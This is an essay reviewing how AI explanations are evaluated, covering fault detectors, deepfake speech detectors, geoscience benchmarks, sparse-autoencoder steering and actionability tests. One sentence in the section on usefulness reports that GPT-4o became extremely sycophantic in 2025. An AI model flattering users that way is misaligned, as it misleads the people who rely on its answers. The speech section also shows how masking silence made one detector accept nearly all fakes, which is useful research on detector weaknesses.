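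In one real failure, the supply of hot water turned cold at 11:40. By 11:54, the explanation assigned 74% of the blame to the hot-water valve, which was fully open, compared with half open in the normal readings. By 12:24, the airflow had risen to compensate for the cooling room, and the valve received 43% of the blame and the airflow 41%. But the valve had only opened in response to the cold water, so the blame fell on symptoms. Sipple and Youssef accept that an explanation supplies symptoms, and they leave the root cause for a technician to work out, preferably from the earliest abnormal readings.

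They tested the method on 53 real failures that technicians had labelled with the part they replaced or reconfigured. An explanation succeeded if it identified at least one measurement associated with the fault. For a broken damper, for example, it had to include the airflow or the airflow setting. The method succeeded in 51 cases (96%). The other two devices had gone unrepaired for a long time after they first failed.

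This rule is lenient. If a device reports ten measurements and a program names three of them at random, it will find a single faulty one 30% of the time. Its chances improve if it names more measurements or if the fault affects more of them:

| Measurements named, out of 10 | One is linked to the fault | Two are linked to the fault |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30% | 53% |
| 5 | 50% | 78% |
| 8 | 80% | 98% |

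Sipple and Youssef don't say how many measurements an explanation could name, so nobody can calculate how far 96% is above chance. Guessing would reach 96% only if explanations named most of the available measurements. That seems unlikely, since two measurements received 84% of the blame in their example, but limiting each explanation to one or two measurements would have ruled it out.

They also used a stricter score, on 406 readings from a device with a faulty temperature sensor. Technicians marked which of the device's 12 measurements were relevant, and Sipple and Youssef gave each of those an equal share of the blame. The error is the average gap between these shares and the explanation's. It was 7.5% for Integrated Gradients, 13.1% for SHAP and 13.8% for LIME. Because the error is averaged over 12 measurements, 7.5% means that about 45% of the blame would have to move to match the technicians'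 label, if the blame adds up to 100%. Some of that gap may come from the equal shares, which the technicians had no practical way to refine.

*An Order-Invariant and Interpretable Hierarchical Dilated Convolution Neural Network* (2023) applies a stricter rule to faults in a chemical plant, where the variable with the highest score must be the true root cause. SHAP met this rule for both faults the paper analyses. Two faults are a very small sample, though a program would rarely meet the rule by chance.

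Leniency is easy to fix, but a deeper problem with these tests is that a repair record describes the device, whereas the explanation is supposed to describe the detector. If the detector had picked up a broken damper only through the room's temperature, an accurate explanation would name the temperature and could be marked wrong. A program that made no use of the detector and always named the measurements that most often accompany repairs might score well. To test the explanation, someone could set the measurement it named back to its normal value and see whether the alarm stops. The repair record could then be used to check separately whether the detector was responding to the fault.

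### Cues in deepfake speech

A deepfake speech detector classifies a recording as human speech or a program's imitation of it. Every detector will flag some genuine speech by mistake, as King (2025) notes in *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection*. A speaker whose real voice is flagged would presumably want to know what in the recording caused it.

Staněk, Jirmusová and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Deepfake Speech Detectors Actually Hear?*, tried to find out for three detectors, called AASIST, CA-MHFA and SLS. They worked in three steps:

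1. They used Integrated Gradients to compare each recording with average genuine speech, and added up the results for every 20-millisecond slice. This shows when in the recording the evidence occurs.
2. Three researchers who specialise in deepfake speech examined 100 recordings, marked the region with the strongest attribution and chose a name for it from a list. The names included silence, breath, codec noise (distortion from audio compression) and the articulation of a phoneme, which is a unit of speech sound such as "s". This took about 40 hours of work.
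3. They masked cues of these kinds throughout the full evaluation set and measured how much worse the detectors became.

Only the second step needs a person to judge what a cue is. People also have to choose what to mask and what to replace it with, but after that the third step gives the same result whoever runs it.

According to the human labels, AASIST relied mostly on silence and background sound, CA-MHFA on individual phonemes, and SLS on word boundaries and the overall spectrum of the sound. The table gives each detector's equal error rate, which is its error rate when the threshold makes it miss fakes as often as it flags genuine speech:

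| Change to the recordings | AASIST | CA-MHFA | SLS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.06% | 5.26% | 3.98% |
| Silence masked | 5.08% | 5.32% | 4.54% |
| Loud phonemes masked | 17.81% | 5.17% | 4.03% |
| One band of frequencies weakened | 4.53% | 5.55% | 4.53% |
| Loud sounds softened, then everything amplified | 6.78% | 7.67% | 7.32% |

The effect of silence is clearer with the thresholds unchanged. Masking the silence made AASIST accept 99.99% of the fakes as genuine, up from 4.06%. SLS accepted 47.01% and CA-MHFA only 5.50%. This is good evidence that AASIST responds to silence. But the researchers filled the gaps mostly with average *genuine* silence, which pushed the scores of all recordings towards "genuine". With a new threshold, AASIST could still separate real from fake almost as well as before, so it must have had plenty of other cues.

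The detector CA-MHFA was labelled as relying on phonemes, but it did very slightly better when the loud ones were masked. Staněk and colleagues suggest that it probably switched to other consonants and to word boundaries. They may be right, since removing one cue has little effect when another is enough by itself, and the "s" sounds that seemed to matter to CA-MHFA may not be among the loudest. Until someone masks those too, the claim rests on the labels.

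Masking the phonemes reduced performance most in AASIST, the detector that was meant to rely on them least. Staněk and colleagues think it reacted to the unnatural edits. Covering part of an X-ray with a black rectangle creates the same problem, so a large drop in performance doesn't prove that the model was using the masked cue.

Software can also name what the model responds to. Taylor, Panariello and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do You Say It Like That?*, used one program to transcribe each recording and another to find when each phoneme began and ended. They then averaged a Grad-CAM map over each phoneme and pause. Pauses received between 7% and 25% of the attribution on average, depending on which system had made the fake. Nobody had to label anything by hand, but the software's only categories were phonemes and pauses, so it couldn't have reported codec noise.

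Taylor and colleagues leave masking to future work and warn that Grad-CAM doesn't establish causes, because a highlighted phoneme may stand in for a correlated property. They also point out that a phoneme is a category in a language, not the sound a speaker makes. Only the sound has a measurable duration and pitch. A physical attribution therefore has to name a property of the sound, such as the unusual length of an *s*, rather than just the *s*. If researchers combined this automatic naming with the masking that Staněk and colleagues used, they could run the whole test without asking anyone what a cue sounds like.

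### Benchmarks with known answers

Masking can show that a cue matters, but not whether an explanation gives it the right amount of credit. Geoscientists have approached this by inventing systems in which they know the right amounts. Mamalakis, Ebert-Uphoff and Barnes (2021), in *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience*, generated a million artificial maps of sea-surface temperature, each with 458 points. They gave every point its own function, which turns the local temperature (relative to its average) into a contribution, and added the contributions to get an imaginary regional climate value:

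F(X) = C₁(X₁) + C₂(X₂) + … + C₄₅₈(X₄₅₈)

Each point's true attribution is its contribution to the climate value, relative to a map of average temperatures. Mamalakis and colleagues trained a network to predict that value from the map. Its predictions accounted for 99% of the variation in the value on new maps, so the researchers could reasonably compare explanations of the network with the true contributions.

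On 100,000 test maps, the average correlation with the true contributions was about 0.8 for the best methods, including Integrated Gradients, and about zero for plain gradients. A gradient measures how sensitive the result is to a point's value rather than how much the point contributed. If a point is 2 degrees colder than average and each degree of warming adds 3 to the result, the point's contribution is −6, but the gradient is +3. A version of another method, layer-wise relevance propagation, highlighted important regions without distinguishing those that raised the prediction from those that lowered it. In one example, it gave the Atlantic a positive contribution when the true one was negative.

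*Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022) extends the idea to networks that classify images. The images contain circles and squares. Each pixel in a circle's outline counts towards one class, and each pixel in a square's outline counts towards the other.

The known answers describe the invented climate rather than the network. Mamalakis and colleagues also explained a linear regression trained on the same maps. Its attributions can easily be calculated exactly, yet their average correlation with the truth was only about 0.55, because the regression had learned the climate poorly. An accurate explanation of a bad model can therefore score low. Even the network might differ slightly from the invented climate. Neighbouring stretches of sea have similar temperatures, so it could rely on one point instead of the next and lose hardly any accuracy. Part of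 the gap between 0.8 and 1 may therefore come from real differences that the explanations correctly showed.

Higgs and colleagues replaced the invented sums with a real set of physical equations, the Lorenz-63 system. It is a simplified model of convection in a fluid, with three variables, and a standard example of chaos. One of its equations is

dx/dt = 10(*y* − *x*)

Anyone can see from this that a small rise in *y* increases the rate of change of *x* by ten times as much, while *z* has no immediate effect. By following such effects through the forecast period, Higgs and colleagues calculated how sensitive the later state is to the current value of each variable. They put these true sensitivities into the formulas of several explanation methods, replacing the gradients of a network trained to forecast the system. This gave them a reference for each family of methods, which they compared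 with the explanations of the network.

Most methods closely matched the reference built from their own type of formula, with correlations of 0.86 to 0.99 between attribution sizes. Against a reference built from another type, the correlations fell to between 0.19 and 0.33. So even when the physics is known exactly, the correct attribution depends on which question it is meant to answer.

The other main result is that the network's explanations tended to depart furthest from the physics in the calm regions of the system, where small errors grow slowly and its forecasts were most accurate. In a calm region, a network can have the wrong sensitivities and still forecast well. Plain gradients can't be the source of this mismatch, because a gradient is by definition the network's own sensitivity. An expert who rejected such an explanation for being bad physics would be rejecting a correct description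 of the network.

Higgs and colleagues warn that a success rate means little without the rate for guessing, because a program that guesses at random which of three variables is most influential will be right a third of the time. The same warning applies to the ventilation study. Higgs and colleagues also admit that their approach depends on knowing the equations exactly. Real weather models only approximate the atmosphere, and where no physical reference exists, researchers fall back on expert judgement.

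### Artefacts, text and properties without instruments

In the last row of the speech table, the researchers reduced the difference between loud and quiet sounds, much as heavy audio compression does. At the old thresholds, AASIST flagged 8.38% of genuine speech instead of 4.06%, and the other two detectors' false alarms also more than doubled. Compression is a measurable process, so "the detector responded to compression" meets the criterion, even though compression has nothing to do with whether a voice is real. If the criterion accepted only properties relevant to the task, it would rule out true explanations of every shortcut.

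Physical attribution suits language models less well. When a hiring model responds to the word "woman" in the name of a chess club, it is responding to text with no physical quantity behind it. If the presence of a word counts as a measurable property, pointing to the word already names it, so the criterion adds nothing to localisation. Some text does report measurements, however. *Uncovering Spontaneous Physics Representations in In-Context Learning* (2025) gave a language model data from physical systems and looked for parts of its internal state that tracked quantities such as energy. The parts that tracked a quantity most closely tended to have more influence on the predicted numbers, but only when the model's predictions were valid. This suggests that the model used something like energy, though energy depends on position and velocity, so those parts may have been tracking one of these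 instead.

Physical attribution is hardest when no instrument measures the property. Sipple and Youssef warn that a diagnosis becomes ambiguous when a device reports too few independent measurements. If nobody records the flow of hot water, a detector can respond to a blockage only through its effects on the valve and the air, so an accurate explanation can name only those. The problem is worse for the networks that predicted patients' race from X-rays, because they responded to something in the images that nobody could name. The criterion would reject every explanation of those networks, including true ones such as "the signal survives when only the finest detail is left". It makes more sense to call such an explanation unfinished than false. Researchers can first describe the operation that removes or preserves the signal, which anyone can repeat, and then look for the physical property.

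Physical attribution is therefore a reasonable requirement for models that work from sensor readings, recordings or scans, as long as someone can alter the named property and run the model again. It can't be required of every good explanation. The refused loan applicant's counterfactual about her income is true and useful, but income, though measurable, isn't a physical property.

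## Actionability: whether an explanation lets someone do something

Under the criterion of actionability, a good explanation must help someone do something better than they could without it. The refused loan applicant, for example, can act on her counterfactual by waiting for a pay rise before she applies again. The comparison makes this criterion hard to meet, because people can repair models and make good decisions without any explanation.

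### What counts as an action

Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, call interpretability research, rather than a single explanation, actionable if it produces insights about a model that inform or guide actions towards some goal outside interpretability. An action is a decision that a person would not have made without the insight. For example, if someone finds an attention head that responds to text in the corner of an X-ray, removing that text from the training images counts as an action, but the finding itself does not.

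They treat actionability as a matter of degree, with two dimensions. Concreteness is how precisely the researchers describe the action, from a vague hope of helping safety research to full instructions. Validation is how well they have tested whether the action helps. "Retrain the model without the hospital markers" is fairly concrete, but it isn't validated until someone retrains the model and counts the errors.

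For actions that change a model, Orgad and colleagues propose four measures:

- Usefulness compared with standard methods, such as prompting (writing better instructions for the model) and fine-tuning (training it further on chosen examples).
- Mechanistic faithfulness, which means that changing the parts named in the explanation has the predicted effect.
- Generalisation to other inputs, training runs and models.
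- Specificity, which means that the change affects the target behaviour and leaves the rest alone.

They propose three more criteria for deployment, where the action is what a person does with the model's output. The most direct is whether people make better or faster decisions with the explanation. The others are whether people understand the explanation and whether it stays much the same when someone repeats the procedure that produced it with small variations. For policy work, the criterion is whether the explanation makes an audit or a rule feasible.

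Researchers can take most of these measurements without asking for an expert's opinion. Understanding is the exception, at least as Orgad and colleagues would measure it. They suggest testing explanations for experts with benchmarks such as T-FIX, which scores an explanation by how well it matches experts' criteria, and testing explanations for everyone else with measures of plausibility. The explanation "the marker" would score badly on both even when it is true, so comprehension questions would measure understanding better.

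In *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI*, Mansi, Kim and Riedl (2026) started with users instead. They interviewed nine doctors and five computer-science teachers, for 72 minutes on average. The doctors imagined choosing a drug dose with an AI system's help, and the teachers imagined placing students in courses. Each participant looked at a picture of the system's screen and described what they would do with it. From the transcripts, Mansi and colleagues catalogued 12 categories of information people wanted and 60 actions they would take with it.

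| Kind of action | Example | Different actions | Times coded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using the AI system | Asking it for more information | 13 | 200 |
| Acting outside the system | Calling a pharmacist | 17 | 270 |
| Changing one's mental state | Setting expectations about an outcome | 30 | 2,190 |

Over four-fifths of the coded actions were therefore mental. One doctor, asked what they would do with information about the model's variables, said they would trust the application more, and added, "I know that's not an active verb." Mansi and colleagues argue that mental actions should count because they direct what people do next. This is reasonable for thinking of alternative treatments. But if trusting a model more also counts, every convincing explanation is actionable, and actionability becomes the same criterion as plausibility.

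The interviews also can't show whether any of the actions would have helped, since nobody treated a patient or placed a student. The information participants mentioned most often was cross-references to sources they trusted, such as research papers and teaching standards. A doctor may find these very useful, but they don't explain the model. Mansi and colleagues point out that participants didn't distinguish between the model, the explanation and the rest of the screen. Their catalogue is a good source of actions to test, but someone still has to measure the results.

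### A fair test

Suppose the X-ray model makes 50 errors on a set of test images. An engineer learns from an explanation that the model relies on the hospital's marker, so she paints out the markers in the training images and retrains the model. This removes 40 of the errors. A second engineer, who hasn't seen the explanation, retrains the model on a new batch of images, as many engineers would try first.

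| Repair | Errors removed | Errors left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 50 |
| Plain retraining | 38 | 12 |
| Repair guided by the explanation | 40 | 10 |

Compared with doing nothing, the explanation seems to deserve credit for 40 errors. But the second engineer removed 38 without it, so it earns credit for only 2:

credit = result with the explanation − best result of a simple method without it

The two engineers need the same time, data and computing power, or the difference in their results could come from those rather than from the explanation. If the guided repair takes an afternoon and plain retraining takes a month, the time saved is also a benefit of the explanation. Training involves random choices, so a difference of two errors could easily be luck, and both engineers should repeat their repairs several times.

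They should also count new errors. If the guided repair causes errors on five images that the model used to get right, and plain retraining does so on one, the net improvements are 35 and 37, and the explanation's credit falls to −2. But the two repairs may fix different images. If doing both removes 47 errors, the explanation adds 9 fixes to those from plain retraining alone.

Chen and Talwalkar (2023), in *Are model explanations useful in practice?*, describe two comparisons of this kind with human participants. In one, fraud analysts reviewed past online purchases, and the researchers already knew which were fraudulent. The analysts did as well with only the model's score to help them as they did with explanations from LIME, SHAP or Tree Interpreter.

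The other comparison used a simplified version of a conference organiser's job of matching papers to suitable reviewers. Most participants who saw highlights from popular explanation methods thought the highlights helped, but this group made worse decisions than people who saw only the model's score. People did better than both groups when they used a tool that highlighted similar passages in the two documents, although this tool doesn't explain any model. The researchers had designed it for the task, which may explain why it did better than the general-purpose explanation methods but doesn't give anyone a reason to use those methods.

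These are only two tasks, and trials with clinicians have had more mixed results. Such studies are also slow, so Chen and Talwalkar suggest screening explanations with software first. They train a program to do the task using the same information a person would see. If it can't detect fraud any better with the explanation, the explanation probably adds little that would help an analyst. The screening result matched the disappointing result for the fraud analysts. Screening can't replace a study with people, though, because people may misread an explanation that contains useful information.

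### Steering language models

Interpretability researchers have made their own version of the fair test for steering, which means pushing a language model's output towards a chosen concept. Sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal state into features, seem well suited to steering. Researchers label each feature with the concept it seems to represent, and this label is a small explanation that steering relies on. For example, turning up a feature labelled "legal language" should make the model write more like a lawyer.

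Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) built *AxBench* to compare such methods with prompting and fine-tuning. Prompting steered models better than every existing method, and fine-tuning came second. *AxBench* also tests how well each method detects a concept. Methods that use the model's internal state did best at this, including difference-in-means, which subtracts the average internal state for texts without the concept from the average for texts with it. Sparse autoencoders weren't competitive at either task. ReFT-r1, a new method introduced in the paper, was competitive at both, so the results don't count against all work on model internals.

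Anyone can write a prompt without knowing what happens inside the model, so steering didn't count in favor of sparse autoencoders. The labels on their features could still be true. A feature may represent legal language even if turning it up is a clumsy way to get a legal document.

Later papers have partly defended sparse autoencoders by choosing the features more carefully. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) selected features with a measure called Δ Token Confidence. This improved the average steering score for all three language models tested, with the largest relative gain in the smallest model. But the comparison was between sparse autoencoders with and without the selection, so it doesn't show that they steer better than a prompt. Orgad and colleagues use the phrase "grading on a curve" for a similar habit, comparing interpretability methods only with each other.

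Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, offer what they call a partial rebuttal. They selected and labelled features with a supervised procedure, which learns from labelled examples. Sparse autoencoders then performed nearly as well as LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small number of added parameters. The paper's full title makes the stronger claim that sparse autoencoders *can* outperform simple baselines. Even if they tied with fine-tuning, they would still be behind prompting in the original ranking.

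Their other finding is more relevant to whether the labels are true. When they selected features using only the interpretability-based parts of their procedure, the features still had surprisingly strong effects on the concepts in their labels. If this holds up, some of the poor scores in AxBench came from picking the wrong features. The original result probably understated how well sparse autoencoders perform, but prompting still looks hard to beat.

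### Should usefulness be the standard?

Some researchers want the whole field to judge its work by whether it helps with a task other than understanding models. Orgad and colleagues summarise two examples from 2025. Nanda and co-authors, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, want researchers to solve specific problems rather than only reverse-engineer models, and to check their progress on smaller tasks that stand in for the real goal. Marks, who wrote *Principles for Picking Practical Interpretability Projects*, is among those who think these problems should be about AI safety. Orgad and colleagues would also count improvements in performance.

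The best argument for this standard is that researchers can use it to tell when they have failed. If a new image classifier is worse than the old one, its test results will show it, but a wrong account of a network may still look convincing enough to get published. Moshkovitz and colleagues make a similar point in reply to people who expect explanation methods to mature as deep learning did, with the theory coming later. They argue that deep learning could manage without a theory because its predictions were measurably improving, and they see no such clear signal in research on explanations. Even at a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of submissions had at least one reviewer who marked them as insufficiently actionable.

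Orgad and colleagues cite an opposing view from Bau (2025), who defends curiosity-driven research because nobody can yet predict which techniques will be useful. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, gives two examples. Number theory seemed irrelevant to practical life until modern encryption. Researchers studying language models discovered induction heads, which help a model continue a pattern from earlier in the text. This discovery later led to better designs for a different type of model, so judging it by its immediate uses would have undervalued it.

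Safety is one area where the field has disappointed Potts, who wrote in August 2025 that he still had no success story to point to. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic in 2025, people noticed from its behaviour, and the developers fixed it by changing its later training and standing instructions. As far as the public knows, analysis of the model's internals played no part. Orgad and colleagues cite one possible success, Anthropic's use of internal activations in a safety audit of its model Claude Sonnet 4.5.

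This disagreement is mostly about which research to support, and it is milder than it sounds because Orgad and colleagues don't want every study to be useful immediately. How to define a good explanation is a separate question. Moshkovitz and colleagues accept that understanding a model may itself be the goal, and an accurate account of how a network adds numbers is still an explanation even if nobody wants to change how it adds.

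The fair test also depends on which other methods are available. Suppose someone improves plain retraining so that it removes 41 of the 50 errors. The credit for "the marker" then falls from 2 to −1, although neither the model nor the explanation has changed. That credit is a sensible measure of whether the explanation is worth obtaining, but it would be a strange measure of how well the explanation describes the model.

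### When a false explanation works

Suppose a program wrongly names the hospital's scanner as the cue the X-ray model relies on. The engineer believes this, collects images from hospitals with other scanners, and retrains the model. Those hospitals happen not to use the marker, so the model learns to rely on it less. 40 of the 50 errors disappear, which is as good a result as the true explanation produced.

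Comparing the result with plain retraining would reduce the credit to 2, but it wouldn't show that the explanation was false. A deletion test would show this, because if the engineer removes the scanner's traces from a flagged image and leaves the marker, the model will still flag it.

In *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, Barez (2026) puts more trust in successful repairs. He argues that if researchers base a repair on where they think the fault lies and it works, they had found the right place. The scanner example shows why this doesn't follow, as does Hase and colleagues' finding that the place where a fact seems to be stored is often not the best place to edit it. A successful repair is still some evidence that the engineer found the fault, especially if she predicted the repair's exact effects in advance. An engineer who blamed the scanner would wrongly predict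 that painting out the markers makes no difference.

Moshkovitz and colleagues consider faithfulness necessary in most cases but make an exception for users who only want to know whether to rely on an output. Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary heat maps, which looked sensible only when the classifier was right, would serve such a user well. A green or red light would too, without being mistaken for an explanation of what the model had done.

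### When an empty explanation works

Explanations can also affect people without telling them anything. Shymanski and colleagues tested this in their online chess study, which taught people to use forks and pins. (A pin attacks a piece that can't move without exposing a more valuable one.) When a learner made a wrong move in practice, the program recommended the right one. Depending on the learner's group, the recommendation came with an empty explanation, an informative one or none. The researchers wrote the explanations, so the study tests how people respond to explanations rather than how well software produces them.

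All three groups then solved test puzzles without help. The score for each puzzle was 1/√(moves × seconds), so someone who needed two moves and 32 seconds scored 1/√64, or 0.125.

| Explanation in practice | Average score in practice | Average score in the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.119 | 0.110 |
| Empty | 0.130 | 0.102 |
| Informative | 0.126 | 0.129 |

During practice, people given empty explanations did significantly better than people given none, but in the test they did significantly worse than people who had been given informative ones. Satisfaction didn't differ significantly between the groups, so the survey doesn't support the claim in the paper's abstract that most explanations increase satisfaction whatever their quality.

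Shymanski and colleagues discarded test attempts that were unfinished, very slow or full of mistakes, which left 208 of 371. If the explanations affected who gave up, this could distort the comparison. The display may also have affected the results, because each explanation briefly blurred the rest of the screen.

The practice scores show why an empty explanation can be a fairer comparison than none. In the test, though, scores with informative explanations were 0.027 higher than with the empty explanation but only 0.019 higher than with no explanation, and the latter difference wasn't significant. Researchers should include both comparisons and credit informative explanations only for their lead over the higher-scoring one.

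Empty explanations are a more serious problem if trust counts as an action. Shymanski and colleagues cite a small study by Eiband and colleagues in which a nutrition app's empty explanations increased people's trust about as much as real ones. Under the broadest reading of the catalogue by Mansi and colleagues, those empty explanations would be actionable.

### Who may change what

In a hospital, the person who acts on an explanation is often a domain expert. So even if experts no longer judge explanations, they could still be involved as users. Whether this is a problem depends on what they are allowed to do.

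Moshkovitz and colleagues complain that most explanation methods give information about a model without specifying what anyone may change, who may change it and under what constraints. For example, a developer may be able to change the training data, while a doctor may want to impose a safety rule but have no authority to retrain the model. In their survey of practitioners, 38.2% had trouble fitting explanations into their work.

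They also offer a checklist of five questions for papers on explanation:

1. Does the paper define precisely what it is trying to explain, for whom and for what use?
2. Could an experiment prove its claims false?
3. Does it test faithfulness in a way that suits its aim?
4. Does it describe a concrete use in the real world?
5. Does it test the explanations with people in the intended setting, or at least with a measure that researchers have validated for the task?

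The checklist would catch many weak papers. Moshkovitz and colleagues had a language model classify 617 papers from leading machine-learning conferences, and 76% claimed to demonstrate or discuss a practical effect, but only 11% included a user study. Oddly, the checklist doesn't ask who may change what. For the explanation that the X-ray model relies on the marker, the answers might be:

| Person | What they may change | Limit | How to measure the benefit |
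|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | The training images and the model | The repair must not cause new errors elsewhere | Errors removed, compared with plain retraining |
| Radiologist | Her own diagnosis | She may not alter the model | Correct diagnoses, in patients whose disease other tests have settled |
| Hospital manager | Where the hospital uses the model | Staff must still read every X-ray | Missed cases before and after the change |

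Even the radiologist's test fits an expert-free definition, since it measures her diagnoses rather than her opinion of the explanation.

Whether an explanation is useful can also depend on who is using it. Moshkovitz and colleagues call a counterfactual practically useless if it suggests changing something fixed, such as a person's age or race. Such a counterfactual is useless to an applicant who wants a loan next month, but if it shows that the bank would have lent to her had she been of another race, it could be very useful to her lawyer.

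Barez would give experts much more power. He proposes a system, not yet built, in which a family doctor could question a medical model in ordinary language and have it corrected. In his example, the model advises on surgery and the doctor asks which biological factors affected its advice. A second model, trained to answer questions about the first one's internal state, lists the patient's heart condition and age as the main factors, but also includes hair colour. The doctor replies that hair colour shouldn't matter. A third program chooses an editing method and permanently changes the first model's weights.

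Barez would judge explanations by whether they help experts catch mistakes. Experts would see predictions with known errors, and researchers would count how many they caught, how quickly, and how many correct predictions they wrongly rejected. The researchers would compare these results with those of experts given no explanation, the model's own written reasoning, or ordinary saliency maps. This is a fair test of actionability, except that it doesn't include a comparison with an empty explanation, one that carries no information.

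In daily use, however, nobody would have marked the errors beforehand. The doctor's judgment alone would be enough to start a repair that affects every later patient. That seems safe for hair colour, but the oncologist who disliked protein cluster A could have made her cancer detector permanently worse. Barez plans to check each repair for side effects. A hospital could go further and adopt a doctor's proposed change only if it improves results for patients whose outcomes it already knows.

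The check on the repair in his example also has a flaw. The system edits the first model until the second one outputs "no" when asked whether hair colour influenced the decision, then verifies the repair by querying the second model again. But the edit might have changed only the signs that the second model relies on, leaving the influence of hair colour in place. A more reliable check is to change only the hair colour in a patient's record and see whether the advice about surgery changes.
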